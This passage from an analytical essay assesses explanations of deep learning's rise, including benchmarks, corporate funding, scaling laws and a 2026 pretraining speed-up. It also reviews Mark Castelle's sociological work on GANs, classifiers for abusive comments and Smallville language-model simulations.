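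The timing fits AlexNet well but gives less support to an explanation based on benchmarks alone. Benchmarks had been around since 1987, and for 25 years several families of methods took turns leading on them. Benchmarks can explain why the field moved so quickly and completely to one method once it pulled ahead. If a researcher's career depends on beating the best published score, the safest plan is to slightly improve the method that achieved it. Koch and Peterson have no similar field without benchmarks to compare with AI, so the size of this effect is a matter of judgment.

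Corporate money also helped deep learning succeed. Google bought the Toronto team's company for $44 million within months of the contest. By 2022, according to Koch and Peterson, Google, Microsoft and Meta were spending at least $20 billion a year on AI research, while the US government was spending a little over $6 billion. Several people they interviewed at large companies said the companies' influence had fixed the field on building bigger networks.

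The benchmark is arguably the most "epistemic" of the non-technical parts. Replacing a learning curve with a table of scores can change which of two methods researchers consider better, even if neither method has changed.

### Scale, and what it needs

Koch and Peterson attribute deep learning's victory itself to scale, although their title emphasizes benchmarking. In their view, deep learning won because it could make better use of large datasets and fast chips than its rivals could, not because of a major intellectual advance. They quote the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in 2022 compared LeCun's 1989 network with its successors and found that, apart from size, "not much has changed in 33 years on the macro level."

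Researchers describe the benefit of size with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs. In a simple version, a model's loss (its error in training) is a × C⁻ᵇ, where C is the amount of computation and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, ten times more computation multiplies the loss by about 0.89. A loss of 2.00 then falls to 1.78, and another tenfold increase brings it to 1.59. The gains are dependable, but each is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much computation.

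AlexNet itself gives some evidence that size was not the only reason for its success. Each of its convolutional layers held no more than 1% of the weights, yet removing any one of them made the results clearly worse. A defender of scale could answer that these layers reuse their weights across the image, so they do far more of the computation than their share of the weights suggests, but the arrangement of the weights still mattered as well as their number.

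The philosopher Rothschild (2026) takes this objection further in *The New Associationism*. His topic is what AI implies about human learning, but he also argues that the successes came from particular kinds of deep network trained with backpropagation, not from neural networks in general. These include convolutional networks and the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The transformer can relate any word in a passage to any other, and today's language models are built on it.

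Rothschild also credits a series of ideas about what to train networks on. AlexNet learned from images that people had labelled. Language models hide a word and predict it from the words around it, so the text supplies its own labels. Image generators learn to predict the random noise that a program has added to pictures. In chess the only outside feedback is a win or a loss after dozens of moves, so the program learns to predict how promising each position is, using its own later estimates as targets. Each idea turned an unfamiliar problem into one that gradient descent could handle.

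Deep learning's success is hard to explain by scale alone, because training models to predict hidden words made the larger scale possible. Li needed two years and a crowd of paid workers to label ImageNet, and nobody could have labelled the text of the internet that way. Rothschild's case rests on examples, not experiments, so it can't establish how much of the success came from the ideas and how much from the hardware. His argument supports several causes over one, but all the causes he lists are technical, so it doesn't support the claim that institutions were among them.

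### The speed-up of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist was unusually direct in stating the opposite view. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that modern AI techniques mostly harness the intelligence produced by one simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data, though they may look diverse. He also published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text.

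The measure is perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss in pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI makes as much progress in about six months as it did in three or four years at the old rate.

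Under a standard scaling law, progress should slow. If a company multiplies its computation by the same factor every year, the loss shrinks by the same proportion, so each year's improvement is smaller than the last. A sevenfold acceleration therefore requires either a sudden jump in computation or better ways of using it. François Chollet, a Google engineer whom Koch and Peterson interviewed, had said that scaling had been giving diminishing returns for years and that researchers would eventually have to explore new directions. The acceleration doesn't contradict this, since new methods may have produced it.

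A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* gives some support for that reading, attributing a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to gains in computing efficiency rather than the amount of computing. But the forum user gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up on the larger training runs it had missed.

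That story is plausible, and it would make the break partly a one-off. It would also count against scale as the only explanation, because a company with plenty of chips would have spent two years unable to turn them into a better model. Loss figures can't decide between the two accounts unless we also know how much computation each model used. If the fast rate continues well into 2027, a backlog will be a much less likely explanation.

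Pretraining loss also leaves out part of what makes current models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also published a falling loss curve, this one for the AI company Anthropic, but noted that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Pachocki can reply that reinforcement learning only draws out what pretraining put there, but his measure would still leave out a stage of training that produced a large improvement.

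An earlier speed-up is similarly hard to attribute to one cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* places it around the arrival of "reasoning" models, when, within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models write out intermediate steps and spending more computation on each answer. One of its measures showed no acceleration. It was based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this set-up. If that is the reason, the rate of progress depends partly on which tasks developers train for.

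## From the essay to a sociology of language models, 2018 to 2026

After the 2018 essay, Castelle wrote more about what kind of learning deep learning is, and what happens to language when machines process it, than about why deep learning works. He wrote first about programs that make images, then about programs that sort comments, and by 2026 about language models that exchange text with each other.

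### Two networks and a habitus

"Social Theory for Generative Networks (and Vice Versa)" is the companion piece from September 2018. Castelle returned to its subject in *The Social Lives of Generative Adversarial Networks*, a January 2020 conference paper. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN) in 2014. It is a pair of neural networks, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives either a generated image or a real one from a training collection and estimates the probability that the image is real.

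Suppose the discriminator assigns a real photograph a 0.9 probability of being real and a fake one 0.2. Its loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.8, or about 0.33. In the most common version of the method, the generator's loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the generator changes its weights so that its next image gets 0.5, its loss falls to 0.69 and the discriminator's rises to 0.80. The discriminator then adjusts its weights, and the two keep alternating, ideally until the discriminator is no more accurate than chance.

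The generator never receives a real photograph, so it learns about faces, for example, only through the discriminator. People would call either network "an AI", so Castelle asks whether learning that consists of two AIs interacting should count as social.

He pursues the question through Pierre Bourdieu, the French sociologist who studied how schools preserve class differences. Bourdieu's central concept is the habitus, a lasting set of dispositions that people acquire from their upbringing and mostly can't put into words, such as a regular concertgoer's sense of when not to clap. The habitus governs both how people classify things and how they act, so people judge other people's clothes and choose their own with the same taste. Similarly, one network in a GAN classifies and the other produces, and each learns from the other.

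Castelle also points to a historical parallel. Bourdieu wanted to explain how behaviour can be regular when nobody is following a rule. In the 1980s Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to produce both regular English past tenses, such as "walked", and irregular ones, such as "went", without giving it any rules. This parallel is probably the most solid part of the comparison, and it applies to neural networks generally, with or without a discriminator.

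The comparison with schooling is looser. Backpropagation runs through the discriminator into the generator, so the generator receives the direction in which every pixel should change, which is far more detailed than the feedback a pupil gets. A teacher would also notice many copies of the same essay, but a basic discriminator scores images one at a time, so a generator can do well by making near-copies of a single convincing face. This failure is known as mode collapse.

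The larger difference is that Bourdieu used the habitus to explain inequality. Children from different classes arrive at school with different dispositions, and the school rewards some dispositions over others. A GAN has no social classes, and "real" means only that an image belongs to a collection somebody put together. Finding an equivalent of Bourdieu's school would mean studying the people who chose the images, which leads back to the institutions in the 2018 essay's thesis.

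### Comments without their conversation

Castelle's October 2018 study of abusive language was partly a response to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had told the US Senate in April that AI tools might grasp the "nuances" of hate speech within five to ten years. Castelle objects that this treats an insult like a subtle shade of colour, which a good enough pattern recogniser could detect from the sentence alone.

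He contrasts it with the philosopher J. L. Austin's view that people do things by speaking. Austin distinguished the words a person utters from what the person does in uttering them, such as promising or threatening, and from the effect on the listener. A classifier given a single comment receives only the first of these, the words.

Castelle uses the term "language ideology", from linguistic anthropology, for a set of beliefs about what language is, and he does not mean it as an insult. One such belief is that words have stable meanings and that people use them mainly to pass on information. This belief was built into his own networks, since each word was input as the same list of 300 numbers wherever it appeared.

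Besides the comments from Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, he used 15,000 Facebook posts and comments, many of which mixed English with Hindi. Raters had marked these as overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive or not aggressive, and he merged the two aggressive categories. In the table, precision is the share of comments flagged by a network that were labelled offensive in the data, and recall is the share of comments labelled offensive that the network flagged.

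| Source | Offensive comments in the test set | Convolutional network: precision, recall | Recurrent network: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 327 of 3,000 | 74%, 76% | 83%, 76% |
| Facebook | 354 of 601 | 77%, 73% | 75%, 85% |
| Stack Overflow | 114 of 3,000 | 56%, 19% | 59%, 22% |

The Facebook results are weaker than they look. A program that marked every comment as aggressive would have a precision of 59% and a recall of 100%. The recurrent network marked 41% of the harmless comments as aggressive.

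The low precision on Stack Overflow was partly due to the labels. Across two samples held back from training, both networks marked the same 75 comments as offensive, and users had flagged 52 of them. Castelle read the other 23 and thought only two were clearly harmless. One of the other 21 told a user to answer the question or stop wasting their time. If these 21 doubtful cases count as correct, the networks' joint precision rises from 69% to 97%. That estimate is generous, because a few of the 21 are offensive only in some settings. Castelle also doesn't report showing them to independent readers, though he did so with the comments the networks missed.

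The missed comments show most clearly what the data had lost. One was "please post *code,* not screenshots". Another corrected somebody's English with "the phrase is 'want to.'" Either could be friendly advice or a put-down in front of strangers, and a reader would need to see the surrounding exchange to tell which.

Flagging also changed the conversation itself, because the site removed a comment when a small number of users flagged it as rude. Castelle therefore describes the Stack Overflow data as a record of people intervening in a conversation, whereas the Wikipedia raters were describing comments they had no part in. The networks received both as the same kind of label. In the Wikipedia data, most of the comments the networks missed had odd spellings, a problem that other researchers were already tackling with models that process text letter by letter.

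Castelle blames the datasets for leaving out context and does not conclude that neural networks can't handle it. He suggests adding Stack Overflow's public records of questions, answers and votes, but admits that the site's removal of flagged comments makes this difficult.

The objection to fixed lists of numbers became much weaker within a year or so, because newer language models represent a word differently depending on the words around it. The complaint about missing conversations still applies.

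### Studying models from end to end

Roberge and Castelle widened this approach in the introduction to *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning* by calling for an "end-to-end" sociology. Engineers use the phrase for training a single network to do a whole task, such as turning recorded speech into text, instead of building each stage separately. Roberge and Castelle mean that sociologists should study both how people make models and what the models do once in use.

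The study of abusive comments is a small example of why this helps, because how users supplied the labels explains much of what the classifiers missed.

The introduction also distinguishes meaning without context from reference in context. The word "tomorrow," for example, always means the day after the day of speaking, and a model can learn that from the words around it in millions of sentences. Which day it refers to depends on when somebody says it. A chatbot can work this out if its developers supply the date, so what a model can do here depends on what people choose to feed into it.

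In another chapter of the book, Tyler Reigeluth and Castelle ask what kind of learning machine learning is. They draw on Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s, to treat learning as a social relation. Vygotsky held that children first do things with other people and only later on their own. A child who can't finish a puzzle alone may finish it when a parent asks where the corner pieces go. Vygotsky thought a teacher could learn more from this gap between unaided and aided performance than from the unaided score.

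Supervised training offers little of this. The rater who labelled a comment "offensive" gives no reason, and training gives the network no way to get one. The objection an engineer might raise, that only the result matters, is fairly weak for abusive language, because the result was poor exactly where the missing explanation would have helped. The objection is stronger for tasks such as reading digits, where there is little to explain.

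### Why sociology neglected language

By 2026 the most prominent neural networks were ones people talked to. In *Is Language Social Action?*, Castelle (2026) argues that sociologists were badly prepared for them because their discipline had rarely treated language as central to social life.

He traces the neglect to sociology's founders. Auguste Comte kept the study of signs out of his science of society, and Marx, Weber and Durkheim paid little attention to how people speak or write. Weber wrote about the orders and files of bureaucracies but not about their wording. In the 1960s Erving Goffman and Harold Garfinkel examined everyday talk closely, but mainly as evidence of other things, such as how people keep an encounter orderly. Most sociologists after them took their view of language only from Austin.

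Sociologists who used computers avoided the question of how people use language in two main ways. Some built agent-based models, which simulate many individuals who follow simple rules. These agents cooperate, trade and move to new neighbourhoods, but Castelle has not found any that speak. He attributes this to an idea of action borrowed from economics, in which a person picks the best option from a short list. Others analysed large collections of text, for instance by sorting documents by the words they contained. They used the text to measure society but did not ask what people were doing when they wrote it.

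In Castelle's view, science and technology studies, which examines how scientists and engineers work, did little better. Linguistic anthropologists had the opposite weakness, since they treated language as central to social life but rarely paid attention to computers.

As evidence that the neglect has been harmful, Castelle observes that papers at leading language-technology conferences increasingly cite linguistic anthropologists and Goffman on how well models handle culture, but almost never cite contemporary sociological theory. He gives three examples but no count, so it is hard to tell how common this is. The history is more convincing, partly because he includes exceptions. Chicago sociologists were studying immigrants' letters in 1918, and in France Sylvain Parasie and Jean-Philippe Cointet were treating online comments as social actions by 2012.

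### A town made of text

Castelle's main example of a different approach is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character starts with a paragraph describing who it is. A program then repeatedly prompts ChatGPT for the character's next action, and the answers, plans and conversations are all in ordinary English.

Park and colleagues took inspiration from *The Sims*, a computer game in which characters have numerical needs such as hunger and comfort. These numbers fall over time, and a character responds by choosing a nearby object. Characters in Smallville have no such numbers. A language model can only choose the next token, repeatedly, from a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in economics, a player chooses between two moves each round, so ten rounds allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. A language model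 choosing ten tokens has 100,000¹⁰, or about 10⁵⁰, possible sequences.

Most of those sequences are gibberish, and having many options doesn't make an activity social. Castelle puts more weight on a theory by the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who doubts that actors exist before their actions and sees actors as by-products of what they repeatedly do. Smallville fits this theory surprisingly well because the same model runs every character, so a character consists only of its description and the growing record of what it and others have said and done.

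Castelle cautiously suggests that such simulations may be an "existence proof" that language is social action. They show that a program can produce recognisable social behaviour from language alone, without rewards or a list of needs. But in Smallville, an action such as going to a café consists of a sentence describing it, so language was bound to be enough. It may not be enough in a town with material constraints such as rent and weather. Park and colleagues compare their characters to animated Disney figures and deny that the characters have genuine agency.

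They also noticed that the characters tended to talk too formally, and guessed that this came from instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. If so, a decision made at OpenAI affected how everyone in the town spoke, and an end-to-end sociology should identify links of this kind.

Castelle says the models differ from people in that they have no bodies and don't update their weights after each interaction. Getting them to update this way is a research problem called continual learning, which he describes as still unsolved. A Smallville character can look up a note that its neighbour was rude yesterday, but the rudeness doesn't change the underlying model's weights. These differences also limit the earlier comparison with Bourdieu's habitus, which is bodily and builds up over years of practice.

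The sociologists Austin Kozlowski and James Evans wrote in 2025 that modellers had relied on simple rules in the older simulations because realistic actors were so hard to specify and simple models were easier to interpret. Castelle openly disagrees with this explanation, which he thinks is too polite. He argues that many in the field were hostile to the idea that language makes up much of social life, and became interested in it only once language models worked.

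Both explanations probably hold, for different people. Nobody could have built Smallville in 1996, and Castelle notes that conversational software disappointed for a long time afterwards. That excuses the people who built simulations, but not those who analysed text, who had as much human language as they could store and mostly treated it as a measuring instrument.

The 2026 article comes nearest to the ensemble idea when it discusses Hans-Jörg Rheinberger, a historian of science who studied how the things that puzzle researchers become dependable laboratory tools, and how tools become puzzles again. Castelle applies this to language models. Computational linguists worked from the idea that language is a matter of which words occur together. Experiments turned that idea into a machine, which social scientists now have to interpret, so the exchange between knowledge and technique involves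 more than one discipline.

### Who has used the work

Few scholars appear to have cited the 2018 essay. Castelle doesn't cite it in either the study of abusive language or the 2026 article. Scholars have cited the GAN paper and his book with Roberge more often.

Katja de Vries cites the GAN paper in *You never fake alone. Creative AI in action*, which considers how programs that generate convincing fakes will affect democratic debate and how to regulate them. She explains a GAN as a game between two people who know nothing about Jane Austen. One must write passages that could pass for Austen's without having read any of her work, and the other must tell these passages from real excerpts. Each is punished for failing. Like Castelle, de Vries presents a GAN's learning as something that happens between two parties.

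She also contrasts GANs with evolution. Birds descended from dinosaurs without having to resemble them, whereas a generator succeeds only by producing output that resembles what already exists. The point is hers, but it suits Castelle's use of Bourdieu, whose central subject was how a society reproduces itself.

De Vries, however, analyses the effects of GANs using the work of the literary theorist A. J. Greimas, who analysed stories by the roles their characters play. The same program could be a helper in a story about fairness when it adds synthetic faces to a dataset with too few women, and an opponent in a story about an election when it produces a fake video of a politician. Greimas's roles are more useful to a regulator than the habitus because they direct attention to what someone is using the program for. They explain little about how the program came to produce its output, and Castelle's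 approach is stronger on that question.

The book's influence is harder to judge. McKelvey et al. (2024), introducing a journal issue on AI and its publics, cite Roberge and Castelle's introduction to the book as one of four works on the future of critical AI studies. This shows that the chapter has a place in that field's literature, but the citation is brief, and Fenwick McKelvey had contributed a chapter to the same book.
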